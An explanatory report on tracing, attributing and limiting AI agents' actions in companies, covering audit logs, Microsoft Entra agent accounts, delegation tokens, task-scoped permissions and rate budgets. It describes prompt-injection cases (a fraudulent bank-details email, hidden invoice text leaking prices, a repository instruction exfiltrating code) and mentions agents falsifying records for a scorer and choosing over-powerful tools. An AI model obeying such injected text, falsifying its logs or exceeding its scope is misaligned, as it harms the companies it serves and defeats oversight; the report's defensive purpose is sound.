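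The process that paid the invoice might run for three minutes, and the auditor might not open the log for a week. She could interview an employee or examine a server that is still running, but with a short-lived agent she has only the evidence the company saved at the time. A useful record of the payment would include the following.

| Item | Entry for invoice 4471 | How it helps the auditor |
|---|---|---|
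| Creator | Process started at Alice's request; the head of accounts owns the agent | Identifies whom to ask |
| Permissions | Read the invoice and order; pay €1,840 | Separates a misuse of access from a failure to restrict it |
| Model version | The exact model and the agent's configuration | Allows a later test under similar conditions |
| Instruction | Alice's message and the agent's standing instructions | Allows a comparison between the request and the action |
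| Tool calls | Each file opened and request sent, with times and results | Reconstructs the sequence of events |
| Sub-agents | payment-agent-02, with the permissions it received | Leads to the next set of records |
| End time | 10:43, task complete | Makes any later use of the agent's credentials suspicious |

SC Media's list of what to log covers most of these but omits the model version and the instruction, both of which the auditor needs. Without the instruction, she can't tell whether the agent disobeyed Alice or did what Alice asked. Some systems identify an agent's standing instructions by a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the text. The auditor can use a hash to confirm that a saved copy is genuine, but she can't recover the text from it, so the company has to save the text as well.

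*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) proposes a longer trail called "decision–action lineage". It runs from the source data through the model's inference and decision to the action and its effects, with an entry for each handoff between agents. For invoice 4471, it might begin with the email containing the invoice and end with the bank's confirmation.

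These details are usually spread across several systems. The login server records which permissions it granted, the finance system records the payment, and the platform that runs the agent records the instruction and tool calls. If the systems share no identifier, the auditor has to match entries by timestamp, which becomes guesswork when a hundred copies of the agent are working in the same minute. The fixed workflow identifier that Prasad and colleagues propose would solve this if every system logged it.

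A detailed record of an agent also shows what its users do, and South warns that the traceability needed for audits can produce sensitive profiles of those users. Jones and colleagues advise putting only the minimum necessary data in a token, which may mean using a pseudonym instead of the user's name. The bank gateway does not need Alice's whole message to pay an invoice, so the company can keep the message in its own protected log.

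### How many organisations can tell the difference

A widely repeated figure suggests that most organisations cannot yet trace actions to agents and the people behind them. According to a press release from the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit industry body, 68% cannot clearly distinguish human from agent activity (*More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human*, 2026).

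The full report makes a weaker claim. In *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026), 32% of respondents said they could distinguish the two "very clearly", and the 68% is everyone else, including anyone who could tell them apart fairly well. The press release and SC Media's summary both leave out the word "very". In the same survey, 69% agreed that they could trace an agent's actions to the underlying context or initiator, though only 25% agreed strongly.

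The survey drew 228 responses from IT and security professionals in January 2026. Aembit, the identity vendor that published Davé's article, paid for the survey and helped write the questions. The Alliance's analysts interpreted the results. Aembit benefits if companies believe they have this problem, so the wording of the questions deserves some scrutiny. Even a random sample of this size would have a margin of error of about six percentage points.

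The press release also overstates the share of organisations using agents in production. It gives the share as 85%, apparently because only 15% of respondents chose the answer that they did not, but 18% reported no use of agents at all.

In Baron's figures on identity, 52% of respondents reported using an application or workload identity, 43% a shared service account, 36% a dedicated identity for the agent, and 31% a human user's identity. Respondents could choose several answers. The survey counted the organisations that use each arrangement, not the agents, so it does not support Baron's conclusion that most agents borrow an identity. A company with one agent on a borrowed account and 500 with their own identities would appear in both groups.

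The survey does support the more modest conclusion that risky arrangements are common and that many security staff lack confidence that they can tell agents from people. But it measured opinion and did not test whether respondents could work out from a log who had done what.

Responsibility was similarly unsettled. When an agent does something unintended, 28% of respondents would hold the security or IT team responsible, 25% the developers and 18% the business or product owner. Only 6% chose the user who had started the agent, and 15% were unsure. So at most of these companies, the "sub" entry would not name the person who answers for the agent. A registry could settle who is responsible in advance, but only for agents the company knows about. In a separate survey, the Cloud Security Alliance found that 82% of enterprises had unknown AI agents in their environments.

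### What a valid signature leaves open

Suppose Alice's company has all of this in place when the fraudulent email about bank details arrives, and the agent holds a valid delegation token whose scope covers the paper supplier's record. If the agent acts on the email, the next payment will go to a stranger even though every entry in the log is correct.

The login server signs a token with its private key, and the finance system checks the signature with the matching public key. A successful check proves that someone in control of the private key signed this exact text, but not that the caller is the agent named in the token, because a thief could present the same bearer token. For high-risk transactions, South recommends tokens that work only if the caller also proves that it holds a particular key. This stops someone who has stolen just the token, but an intruder who has taken over the agent's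 process may control the key as well.

A signature also cannot establish which text caused the agent to act. The record may show that the agent opened the email at 10:41 and requested the change at 10:42, which suggests that the email prompted the request. But the agent had also read Alice's message, its standing instructions and perhaps a dozen invoices. Otsuka and colleagues note that the same model can produce different outputs from identical inputs, so rerunning the task once would provide little evidence of which text was responsible.

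The company could run the agent a hundred times with the email and a hundred times without it. If the agent changes the bank details in ninety of the runs with the email and none of the runs without it, the email very probably caused the change. To run this test, the company needs the saved instruction and inputs, and access to the same model version, which its developer may since have withdrawn.

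Alice's intentions are harder to establish. Clicking "pay" in the finance system approves one payment, but when she writes "please sort out the paper supplier", the agent has to decide what that includes. The token proves that the login server let the agent act for her within a certain scope, though that scope can include a change of bank details she never wanted.

A signed record of the user's instruction would help trace an agent's action to the person behind it. South describes Google's Agent Payments Protocol, in which the user signs an "intent mandate" with the general instruction and then a "cart mandate" for the specific purchase. An investigator can compare both mandates with what the agent bought. If the user authorised a task in advance, though, the agent can generate the cart mandate itself when the conditions match, so the user may not see the purchase beforehand. Even the user's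 own signature may be weak evidence of intent if they approve many requests a day. South expects people who receive too many to approve them by reflex. Otsuka and colleagues list five gaps that no current technology or regulation resolves, including accountability through chains of delegation and the verification of intent.

An action can also be a mistake even when it was authorised and intended. If the supplier sends the same invoice twice under different numbers, Alice may tell the agent to pay both, and the signatures will still be valid and the log correct.

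Attribution alone does not prevent any of this. In these examples, the token's scope blocks an action, and the names in the token help people investigate afterwards. South suggests that good audit trails also discourage agents from acting maliciously. They may well make the people who deploy agents more careful. The evidence about the agents themselves is less encouraging, since the OpenAI agents that expected a scorer to read their records looked for ways to falsify them.

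The benefit comes once somebody notices a problem. If the paper supplier phones to ask where its money is, Alice's company can suspend invoice-agent-07, call its owner and list every other supplier record the agent changed that week, before the next payments go out.

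## What happens when an agent gets an account like an employee's?

Invoice-agent-07 has a name, permissions and an owner, but suppliers cannot email it and colleagues cannot add it to a group chat. If Alice's company uses Microsoft 365, Microsoft's office suite, extra permissions will not fix this, because some of the suite's services accept only users. According to Microsoft's *Entra Agent Users*, notes from a project to put an agent into the chat service Teams, an ordinary software identity cannot have a mailbox, file storage, a place in the organisation chart or a Microsoft 365 licence. It also cannot join a Teams channel as a participant or be tagged in a document.

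Microsoft's solution is the "agent's user account" in Microsoft Entra, the service where organisations keep their staff accounts and which issues the tokens for Microsoft's other products. Microsoft advises customers to create such an account only if the agent has to act as a user. Its examples are a long-term "digital employee" with a mailbox and an entry in the personnel system, and an agent that needs a programming interface open only to user identities. An agent that just reads invoices and writes to the ledger doesn't need one, but Ivo, the version of the invoice agent that suppliers can email, does because it needs a mailbox.

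### From blueprint to user account

Setting up Ivo starts with a blueprint, a template that holds the configuration and credentials for one or more agents. The company uses the blueprint to create an agent identity, such as invoice-agent-07. Microsoft requires every blueprint and agent identity to have at least one sponsor, the responsible party, who is perhaps the head of accounts. Microsoft's *Sponsor group type requirements for agent identities* (2026) describes sponsors as "a critical attribution mechanism". A sponsor can disable the agent, but only an owner or administrator can turn it back on.

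The setup ends there for most agents. The user account is optional, and a blueprint cannot create one until an administrator grants it that permission. Each agent identity can have at most one user account, and the link between them is permanent, so the company cannot later reassign Ivo's account to a different agent.

To act as Ivo, the agent's software goes through three steps:

1. It presents the blueprint's credential to Entra and receives a token for the blueprint.
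2. It uses that token to obtain another for the agent identity.
3. It presents both tokens and receives a third, for Ivo's user account.

The agent identity can obtain tokens for its user account without a person taking part. An administrator has to approve this once, and the approval lasts until someone revokes it or deletes the account. *Entra Agent Users* warns against accidentally approving it for the whole organisation, because the agent identity could then obtain tokens for every other agent's user account.

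The third token contains the claim `idtyp=user`. A claim is an entry in a token, like "sub" and "act" in the payment examples, and this one gives the type of identity. The mail service and Teams check that the identity is a user and let Ivo in. An ordinary software identity's token lacks this claim, so interfaces that require a user reject it. The claim does not show whether a person holds the account.

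Microsoft gives the agent identity no credentials of its own, and the user account depends on the agent identity, so both depend on the blueprint's credential. Microsoft's planning guide warns that an attacker who compromises a blueprint may affect every agent identity under it. It recommends separate blueprints for agents that do not already share machines and secrets.

Microsoft calls the last step impersonation because the agent identity acts as the user account. When an agent uses Alice's login, her name hides the agent, but here both identities belong to the agent. However, if Alice asks Ivo in a chat to pay an invoice, the resulting token has Ivo as its subject and doesn't name her. When an agent acts on her behalf through Entra, she is the subject and the agent is the actor. With Ivo, the company would have to keep the chat message to show who authorized the payment.

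### Ivo's account and Alice's

Once the agent has its token, Ivo's account works much like Alice's, but Microsoft has withheld several things that would let the agent sign in or administer systems as a person could.

| Feature | Alice's account | Ivo's account |
|---|---|---|
| Mailbox, calendar and Teams | Yes, with a licence | Yes, with a licence |
| Membership of ordinary groups | Yes | Yes |
| Manager and place in the organisation chart | Yes | Yes |
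| Password or passkey (a login key kept on a device) | Yes | No |
| Privileged administrator roles | Possible | No |
| Role-assignable groups, which can pass administrator roles to their members | Possible | No |
| Custom roles, which a company assembles itself | Possible | Possible since a recent change |

Without a password, Ivo can't give one away on a fake login page. But the fraudulent email about the paper supplier's bank details would work just as well, because its sender wants Ivo to act and doesn't need to log in.

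Without the ban on role-assignable groups, Ivo could get around the ban on administrator roles by joining a group whose members are all administrators. Custom roles used to be banned too. *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, a log of changes to Microsoft's documentation, records that agents' user accounts can now hold them, but still not privileged roles. Older copies of Microsoft's pages still give the previous rule.

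Ivo starts with few permissions of its own. Microsoft describes them as similar to a guest user's, but with somewhat more freedom to look up other users and groups. Ivo will therefore get most of its access from the groups it joins and the licences it receives.

In its planning guide, Microsoft advises against giving an agent an ordinary human account, for three reasons. First, agents fail checks such as multifactor authentication, in which a person confirms a login with a phone or another device. Second, processes that track staff as they join, move and leave may wrongly remove an agent's access. Third, agents would appear beside employees in the address list and in Teams, so colleagues would find it harder to tell agents from people.

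The last reason also counts against the agent's user account. According to *Entra Agent Users*, a digital worker gets an entry in the same address list, a Teams presence and a human manager. Microsoft marks the account as agentic in the directory. An administrator can see the mark in the directory record, but a colleague will see it only if her program displays it.

The logs are also uneven in how they identify agents. Entra's sign-in logs have a field for the type of agent, and an administrator can filter for agents' user accounts. The audit logs, which record changes such as an edit to an account, do not separate agents from other identities by default. Microsoft explains in its FAQ that these logs record anything an agent's user account does as a user's action, so the auditor has to copy the account's identifier and look up what kind of account it is. This lookup addresses Davé's worry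 that investigators may confuse agents with people, but only if the auditor thinks to do it.

Ivo's account can also outlast the agent. If the company deletes the agent identity, the user account can no longer authenticate, but Microsoft says that the account stays in the directory until somebody removes it by hand, and that it does not show as disabled. *Entra Agent Users* says instead that Entra deletes the account automatically. Microsoft's writers seem to have been unsure, since the change log shows that they removed a note asking engineers to confirm the point. An administrator would do well to check. The question may come up more often if companies adopt a policy that Microsoft is previewing, which warns owners after an agent identity has been idle for 60 days, disables the identity after 90 and deletes it after 455.

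### The test of "all member users"

Companies often use dynamic groups in Microsoft Entra. An administrator writes a rule based on account properties, such as department or country, and Entra adds and removes members as those properties change. Alice's company might use a dynamic group for all staff, so that a new employee gets a software licence and access to shared folders on the first morning.

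In August 2026 Merill Fernando, in *Microsoft Entra agent users can join your dynamic groups*, tested whether such a rule would also take in an agent. Fernando, who runs the change log, began with a common rule for "all member users":

```text
(user.objectId -ne null) -and (user.userType -eq "Member")
```

Here `-ne` means "does not equal", `-eq` means "equals", and `null` means a missing value. The rule matches every account that has an identifier and is of type "Member" rather than "Guest". An administrator could easily read it as "all our staff".

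Fernando created an agent's user account in a demonstration tenant (a tenant is one organisation's directory in Entra). The account's type was "Member". He then tested each rule once on a human member and once on the agent, using a Microsoft function that evaluates a rule against a real account without changing any group. The rule for all member users matched both.

To keep agents out, he added a condition:

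```text
-and (user.agentIdentityBlueprintId -eq null)
```

Every agent's user account contains the identifier of the agent's blueprint, and a person's account has no such value. With the extra condition, the rule still matched the human but no longer matched the agent. Fernando also tried a made-up property, and the function rejected it, which is good evidence that the software recognises the blueprint property rather than accepting whatever an administrator types.

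Another suggested version compares the property with an empty piece of text:

```text
user.agentIdentityBlueprintId -eq ""
```

This comparison with empty text looks equivalent but matched neither account. It fails for people because their blueprint identifier is missing, which is not the same as being empty text, and it fails for agents because they have one. Adding it to the staff rule would empty the group. The mistake is easy to make because the function's output shows a person's missing value as a pair of empty quotation marks.

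These were all the results:

| Rule | Human member | Agent's user account |
|---|---|---|
| `(user.objectId -ne null) -and (user.userType -eq "Member")` | Match | Match |
| The same rule with `-and (user.agentIdentityBlueprintId -eq null)` | Match | No match |
| `user.agentIdentityBlueprintId -ne null` | No match | Match |
| `user.agentIdentityBlueprintId -eq "blueprint-app-id"` | No match | Match |
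| `user.agentIdentityBlueprintId -eq ""` | No match | No match |
| `user.identityParentId -ne null` | No match | Match |

The fourth rule selects agents from a single blueprint, once the placeholder text is replaced with the blueprint's application identifier. If the blueprint's object identifier is used by mistake, the rule will match nothing and give no error. The last rule checks for a link from the user account to its agent identity, which people's accounts also lack.

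An agent that joins a group can receive whatever the group gives its members. Fernando's list includes product licences and access to business applications, Teams and shared files. Licences cost money, and if they run out, a new employee would have to wait for one while Ivo held a licence it might not need.

Fernando evaluated the rules against one new agent account in one demonstration tenant, but did not report seeing the agent join a live group and receive a licence. The evidence for that step is Microsoft's documentation, according to which these accounts can join dynamic groups, inherit permissions from them and receive licences through groups. The result probably holds in other tenants, because it depends on how Microsoft's software evaluates a rule. But the test cannot show how many companies have such a rule, or how many agents have already gained access through one.

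In Fernando's tenant, a dynamic group rule could target agents deliberately and could also match them by accident. Administrators should therefore not rely on the older guidance in Microsoft's FAQ, which states that dynamic rules do not support targeting an agent's user account and recommends adding such accounts to groups by hand. A reader could reasonably conclude from this guidance that agents stay out of dynamic groups altogether.

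### When "user" meant "person"

The administrator may have written the staff rule years before the company had any agents. Every member account then belonged to an employee or to someone else the company had chosen to treat as staff, so the administrator had no reason to mention software. Microsoft has since added a kind of user that is not a person. The rule still works as written, so it now admits agents unless someone changes it to exclude them.

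Ivo can get access to the staff folders without anyone deciding that it should. A developer creates the account because Ivo needs a mailbox, and a rule that the developer may never have seen gives the account access to the folders. Narrower rules can do the same. If someone enters "Accounts" as Ivo's department so that it appears in the right part of the directory, a rule for the accounts department may also give it access to the finance team's files.

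The exclusion must be added to each broad rule separately, and Microsoft allows up to 15,000 dynamic groups in a tenant. Fernando suggests starting with groups that grant licences or access to applications or shared resources. He also advises checking the number of members after each change, because a rule that matches nobody can go unnoticed until someone loses access. Some groups should include agents, and he recommends making that choice deliberately.

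Access policies have the reverse problem. Entra's Conditional Access feature checks the circumstances of a request before it issues a token. It can require a second login step, for example, or block a laptop that the company does not manage. A policy assigned to "All users" does not cover Ivo, despite the name. *Microsoft Entra Agent ID* clarifies that policies assigned through the "Users" setting do not apply to agents' user accounts, whether they name all users, selected users or groups. To cover Ivo, the administrator has to choose "Agents" as a separate category.

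So the company can treat Ivo as a user when it grants access but not when it applies the safeguards that go with it. Suppose members of the staff group can open the shared folders, and a policy for all users requires them to use a company laptop to do so. Ivo joins the group through the old rule and gets access to the folders, but the laptop policy doesn't apply to Ivo. Fernando includes Conditional Access among the things to check when an agent joins a group, but as Microsoft currently describes it, a policy aimed at the group would not apply to the agent.

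There is a sensible reason to leave agents out of policies written for people. Ivo has no phone on which to approve a login, so a rule requiring this would lock it out. Microsoft warns that policies designed for users can miss the ways agents obtain tokens. But an administrator who sees "All users" may assume that no further policy is needed.

The controls for agents have improved over the year. In January, *Conditional Access for Agent Identities in Microsoft Entra* (Farooque, 2026) described them as "very limited" compared with those for people and other software. In an earlier version of Microsoft's *Conditional Access for agent identities*, the only way to select agents' user accounts was to select all of them. A policy could respond to signs that an agent was at risk only by blocking it, because an agent cannot complete an extra login step to resolve the doubt, as Alice could.

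By June, according to *Microsoft Entra Documentation Changes* (2026), administrators could apply policies to particular agent accounts. They could also set conditions on where an agent runs, such as a cloud service or an employee's computer, and in some setups require a compliant device or network. *Conditional Access*, another page of the change log, lists a guide to agents with their own user accounts, which repeats the warning that policies for all users and for groups don't cover these agents. The company could now write a policy that blocks Ivo outside the approved network, which is a more useful version of the laptop rule.

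To use these policies, a company needs either the Microsoft 365 E7 package or a licence for Agent 365, Microsoft's product for managing agents, together with a suitable licence for Entra or Microsoft 365. Microsoft's *MC1395007* (2026) announced that the services behind the policies would start reaching those packages in July. A company could therefore have agents in its directory before it has paid to restrict them with these policies.

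The policies also work only where Entra issues the token. If the agent uses an API key to reach a supplier's website, the request doesn't go through Entra. If the agent works on Alice's behalf instead of through Ivo's account, the policies for Alice apply. A location condition then checks where Microsoft's software detects Alice signing in, though the agent may be running elsewhere.

### Microsoft's "agentic users"

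Microsoft first presented these accounts to customers as much like new colleagues. Its *MC1183300* (2025), a November notice to administrators, introduced "agentic users" that would have email addresses, Teams accounts and places in the organisation chart. They would attend meetings, send messages without explicit instructions and learn from their interactions. The notice called them "full-fledged user objects" in the company's directory.

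Employees would find a template for a particular job in Teams or in Microsoft's Copilot store and ask an administrator to publish it. After approval, authorised employees could create an agent from the template and name it. The agent would appear in the organisation chart under its sponsor. Employees could pause or delete agents they had created, and a deleted agent's resources would remain available for 30 days. Microsoft planned to begin with a limited release in mid-November.

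The notice expired on 14 January 2026, but the accounts continue under other names. Microsoft's documentation for Agent 365 describes an "agent user" as a specialised subtype of user identity, which appears to be the same as the "agent's user account" in Entra. This newer wording is more cautious than "full-fledged" and better fits the restrictions on passwords and administrator roles.

Entra Agent ID, the wider system of blueprints and agent identities, was moving from preview to general availability in May 2026. According to Microsoft's project notes, the programming interface that creates agents' user accounts was still a test version that month, so developers had to expect changes. The licensing terms may also have changed. In its 2025 notice, Microsoft said that an agentic user would need no Microsoft 365 or Teams licence beyond the one for Agent 365, but in the project notes it says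 that an agent's user account needs a Microsoft 365 licence to use services such as Teams and email.

Microsoft makes these user accounts an optional addition to an agent's identity. In August it began letting customers move agents built in Copilot Studio, its tool for making agents, to Entra Agent ID, and in September it started moving some of them automatically. *Microsoft Entra Agent ID* describes this as a migration to agent identities.

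A company can also have only a limited number of these accounts. Each one takes up a place in the directory, as an employee's does, and Microsoft's notes give a default limit of 300,000 entries for an organisation with a verified internet domain. Unlike an employee, a short-lived agent might need a new account for each task. The notes estimate that a company with 100,000 employees, each running seven or eight agent sessions at once, could need more than 700,000 accounts.

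The project considered a pool of accounts that agents could borrow and return, but rejected it because permissions and log entries left from one session could attach to the next agent that used the account. Deleting accounts after each session doesn't help much either, since a deleted account counts towards the limit for about two months. The notes recommend user accounts for long-running agents that need a mailbox or other lasting resources. For brief sessions, they recommend lighter identities with no directory entry.

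## How should an agent's permissions and pace be limited?

The groups Ivo joins may give it far more access than an invoice agent needs. The company can instead set the agent's permissions for each task. It can also limit how much the agent does before anyone has time to notice a mistake.

### Agent, user and task

A good starting rule is that an agent may do something only if the agent, the user it acts for and the current task all permit it. Written as sets of permissions:

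```text
allowed = agent ∩ user ∩ task
```

The symbol ∩ means the overlap between sets. The first set is a ceiling the company puts on invoice-agent-07, whoever is using it. The second is what Alice may do herself, and the third is what the job requires, such as paying invoice 4471 for €1,840. The ceiling can include permissions Alice lacks, such as reading payroll totals, if the finance director also uses the agent.

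| Request | Agent | Alice | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay €1,840 for invoice 4471 to the account on file | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Change the paper supplier's bank details | No | Yes | No | Refused |
| Read the payroll totals | Yes | No | No | Refused |
| Pay a different invoice for €900 | Yes | Yes | No | Refused |

Without the user's set of permissions, Alice could ask the agent for anything the finance director can see, which was the problem with svc-finance. Without the agent's set, a vague task such as "sort out the paper supplier" might let the agent change bank details, because Alice can. Without the task's set, an instruction hidden in an email could make the agent do anything that it and Alice are both permitted to do. If the agent runs every night without a user, only the agent's and the task's sets limit it, so the company should keep the agent's own permissions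 narrow.

Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, describes a system in which whoever starts a session declares the task's resources and actions in advance, and the agent cannot widen them later. At each handoff to another agent, software outside the model recalculates the overlap in permissions, and a delegation token can then carry the result. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* advises developers to tie permissions to the current task rather than to a lasting agent identity.

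### Okta's salary test

In June 2026 the identity vendor Okta tested what happens when an agent's access is decided without considering the user's permissions. Okta's *An AI agent is not a service app* (2026) describes a finance server with three scopes: reading one's own salary, reading everyone's, and changing anyone's. An assistant agent requested access on behalf of an engineer entitled to only the first, a pay planner entitled to the first two, and a chief financial officer entitled to all three.

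Okta set up the agent in two ways. In the first, the agent was registered as a service application, a type meant for software with a fixed job, and it exchanged tokens on the user's behalf. In the second, it had its own agent identity, and the login server checked both the user's entitlements and the agent's.

| Request | Service application | Agent identity |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer: read everyone's salary | Granted | Refused |
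| Engineer: read everyone's salary and change anyone's | Granted | Refused |
| Planner: change anyone's salary | Granted | Refused |
| Chief financial officer: all three scopes | Granted | Granted |

Both versions also granted the requests that were within each person's entitlements. The engineer's excessive token named him as its subject and had no "act" entry for the agent. A log based on the subject would have shown him reading the chief executive's salary.

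Okta attributes the difference to the choice of identity, but its own explanation points to a narrower cause, which is that the service application's route checked only the application's grants and ignored the user's. The token exchange standard leaves such checks to the server's policy, so a different login server could check the user's entitlements for a service application too. Okta could also have given the application fewer grants. The test shows that this shortcut can give people access they aren't entitled to, but it doesn't measure how many companies have taken it. Okta sells the remedy and helped write the protocol behind it.

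Okta also uses a different third set. Its overlap covers what the agent, the user and the resource permit, but leaves out the task. If the chief financial officer asks to see his own salary and the agent reads a document with a hidden instruction to change someone else's, his entitlements cover that change too. Okta's check would therefore not stop it, but limiting the task to reading one salary would.

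### Permissions that are harmful together

The overlap can still contain permissions that are harmful only in combination. Suppose the invoice agent is allowed to read all suppliers' quotations so that it can compare invoices with agreed prices. It is also allowed to email suppliers about missing order numbers. One supplier hides text in an invoice instructing the agent to send its rivals' prices. The agent reads the quotations and emails them to that supplier. A system that checks each request separately would allow both steps.

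*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites a reported attack of this kind, in which an instruction in a public code repository led a coding agent to read its user's private repositories and publish their contents. The paper attributes the danger to a combination of private data, content from strangers and a way to send information out, all of which the invoice agent has. Microsoft similarly warns about agents with access to email, files, support tickets and code, since each connection may look low-risk when a company approves it separately.

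One remedy is to consider the agent's earlier actions. Muruaga's system keeps a list of forbidden pairs, such as reading a confidential document and sending an external message. Once the agent has done one, the system refuses the other for the rest of the session. Rules for longer sequences catch an agent that copies the document into an innocent-looking note before sending the message.

To test this, Muruaga inserted the attacker's chosen action directly into an agent's run, so the result did not depend on whether the model would have been fooled. Across four simulated workplaces, data theft succeeded in 75% to 100% of cases without the system and in none with it. In a separate set of 544 data-theft cases, the complete list blocked every attack, but removing a single pair let 39.9% through. Muruaga wrote the lists for these test environments, and a company writing its own may well miss a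 pair. The system is also less effective against an action that is harmful on its own, such as an unwanted purchase. In 510 cases of this kind, 60.4% still succeeded.

Taking a permission away does not remove what the agent has already learned. If the invoice agent gives up access to the quotations, the prices may still be in the text it is working from. In the design by Parkinson and colleagues, a session therefore counts as having handled sensitive data until the system discards that text. Muruaga's record covers only one session, so an attack spread over two can get through.

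The permissions can also belong to different agents. One agent might read the quotations and save a summary in a shared folder, while another that can't access the quotations reads the folder and emails suppliers. In *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, Parisel (2026) proposes mapping which agents can influence one another through shared files or messages, and reviewing their permissions together. This extends the old rule of separation of duty, under which, for example, the person who enters a payment should not also approve it. The map shows possible routes but doesn't establish that anyone could exploit them in practice.

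### When the necessary actions are unknown

The task's set of permissions is the hardest of the three to write. Alice's permissions rarely change, and the company can take its time deciding the agent's ceiling. But "pay invoice 4471" might turn out to require a delivery note, an exchange rate or a message to the warehouse. Zhou and Zhang add in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) that different ways to reach the same goal need different permissions. An assistant preparing a report might process the records itself or send them to an online service, which would disclose them to another organisation.

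*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) tested whether software could work out the necessary permissions from a description of the task. The test used a fictional company with six departments, 600 task descriptions and 15 permissions weighted by risk. Limiting each agent to its department's permissions removed 27.9% of the weighted access it would have had with all 15. Adding a small language model that predicted what each task needed raised the reduction to 84.4%.

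That figure counts every permission removed, including those the tasks needed. On 100 tasks reserved for testing, the small model withheld at least one necessary permission in 21 cases and granted an unnecessary one in 23. Claude Haiku 4.5, a general-purpose commercial model, withheld a necessary permission in 11 cases and granted an unnecessary one in 42. Noyan had decided beforehand that a deployable system must withhold necessary permissions in fewer than 10% of tasks and be right about at least 90% of what it grants, averaged across permissions. Neither model met this standard at any of the six settings he tried. An attacker who can alter the task description can also cause the model to grant more permissions.

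Letting agents choose how much power to use is not a good alternative. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026), a study using simulated tools, found that agents often pick a more powerful tool when a weaker one would do. It also tested what agents do after a tool temporarily fails. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) ran 544 such scenarios on eight models and told the agents how powerful each tool was. This reduced unnecessarily powerful choices by up to 19.3 percentage points, but most models mainly delayed those choices until the standard tools had failed. With an added instruction to use the least power necessary, the best-performing model completed 51.1% of scenarios without a risky tool, up from 18.8%.

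A company can start an agent with few permissions and lend it more when necessary, so it doesn't have to predict every permission the agent will need. Microsoft recommends temporary increases that end automatically when the task does. Parkinson and colleagues propose "elastic least privilege", in which the owner sets an outer limit and the agent can borrow permissions within it for a fixed time. Each loan uses up part of a budget, and more powerful permissions use it up faster.

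In their illustration, a coding agent repairing a failing program borrows permission to read the code, finds the fault, and only then borrows permission to change it. It returns both permissions after the repair. This costs 93 units, whereas borrowing both for 20 minutes at the start would have cost 240. Alice's agent could similarly hold permission to read invoices and orders all day, and borrow permission to pay a single invoice after checking the order. The numbers come from a simulation with invented prices, so they illustrate the design but are not evidence that real agents would economise this way.

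### Limiting the pace

Even a suitable permission does not limit how often an agent may use it. In the talk *Give the Agent a Budget, Not a Token*, Malhotra (2026), an engineer at the AI developer Anthropic, describes an agent that cleaned up unneeded computing jobs. A fault left its filter blank, so it selected every job instead of a few. In 90 seconds it deleted about 200 jobs, affecting the work of roughly 20 engineers. The agent was using Malhotra's own credentials, and he had permission to make every deletion.

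A common way to limit an agent's pace is a *token bucket*. Its tokens are counters, called credits here to distinguish them from the digital passes that agents present to other systems. The bucket holds at most b credits. Each action uses one, and an agent with none left must wait. New credits arrive at a steady rate r until the bucket is full.

In any period of length T, the agent starts with at most b credits and receives at most rT more. It therefore cannot take more than this many actions:

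```text
b + rT
```

For example, suppose invoice-agent-07 has a bucket of 20 credits that refills at two a minute, and someone takes ten minutes to detect a fault and stop the agent. The agent can take at most 20 + 2 × 10 = 40 actions in that time. Without the limit, an agent working at ten actions a second could take 6,000. In Malhotra's incident, the same limit would have allowed 23 deletions in 90 seconds instead of about 200.

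The number b limits the size of a sudden burst, and r determines how much damage a continuing fault can do. In the AISI hacking exercise, three days passed between the start of the unsanctioned activity and the alert, and in that time the bucket in this example would allow 8,660 actions. A refill rate of two a minute is far too high for payments if Alice's department handles 60 invoices a day. With a refill rate of 60 credits a day, the agent could still make a burst of 20 payments on a busy morning, but at most 200 payments in three days.

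A limit on pace gives people time to react, but they also need to know when to look. Malhotra recommends alerts on an agent's total activity, because each action may look reasonable by itself. One of his team's agents opened an investigation whenever a software test failed. One morning it opened far more than usual, and an engineer who responded to the alert saw that dozens of failures had the same cause. The team then told the agent to look for a shared cause before opening separate investigations.

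Software that the agent cannot change should enforce the limit. *Agent Contracts* (2026) distinguishes telling an agent its budget, which the agent may ignore, from having an external monitor count its actions and halt it. Malhotra estimates a sentence of written guidance works about 80% of the time. His team uses such guidance to explain what the agent should do, but a separate program counts the actions and rejects any above the limit.

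### Fifty copies of the agent

If the company runs fifty copies of invoice-agent-07 and gives each its own bucket, they can take 50 × 40 = 2,000 actions in ten minutes without any copy exceeding its limit. A prompt injection in a shared mailbox or a mistake in their common instructions could affect all of them at once, so the company also needs a combined limit on all the actions its agents take for the same responsible party.

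For instance, the head of accounts, who owns the agent, might have a shared bucket of 100 credits that refills at ten a minute. Each action then uses one credit from the copy's own bucket and one from the shared bucket. Each copy is still limited to 40 actions in ten minutes, but all fifty together are limited to 200.

Mohammadi (2026), in *The Irreversibility Budget*, simulated purchasing agents that each had their own rate limit and could place orders of up to $50,000. The company could tolerate a total of $250,000 in losses that it might not recover. A sudden price rise gave all the agents a reason to buy. With ten agents, the separate limits were enough. With fifty, the unrecoverable exposure averaged 2.4 times what the company could tolerate, and with a thousand it reached 48 times. A budget shared by all the agents kept the exposure at about half the tolerated amount, regardless of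 the number of agents.

The multiples depend on the simulation's assumptions about prices, demand and how much money the company can recover, but agents reacting together is a realistic concern. Mohammadi also examined published test runs in which different agents, working on different tasks, encountered the same planted instruction. On average, 84% of the agents took the same external action.

The shared limit has to apply before an action takes effect. Mohammadi tried a circuit breaker that stopped the agents once losses reached the tolerated amount. With a short delay in observing the losses, exposure still rose to 2.2 times that amount. The system must also reserve the budget for an action at the moment of approval. Otherwise, two copies of an agent can see the same last €1,000 in the budget and both spend it.

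The same problem arises when an agent starts helpers. In *Concordat* (2026), a software framework for agents, a helper's budget is taken out of its parent's. An early version accepted negative amounts, so an agent could increase its own budget by assigning a negative one to a helper. The next version fixed this. *Agent libOS* (2026) instead counts each helper's use against the helper and every agent above it in the chain.

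Splitting the budget among helpers stops one from using up the others' shares, but leaves some of it idle when a helper has little to do. A shared budget adapts better to demand, but one faulty agent can exhaust it and stop all work. In Mohammadi's simulation, giving a faulty group of agents its own limit within the shared budget raised the share of its work that a neighbouring group completed from 48% to 89%.

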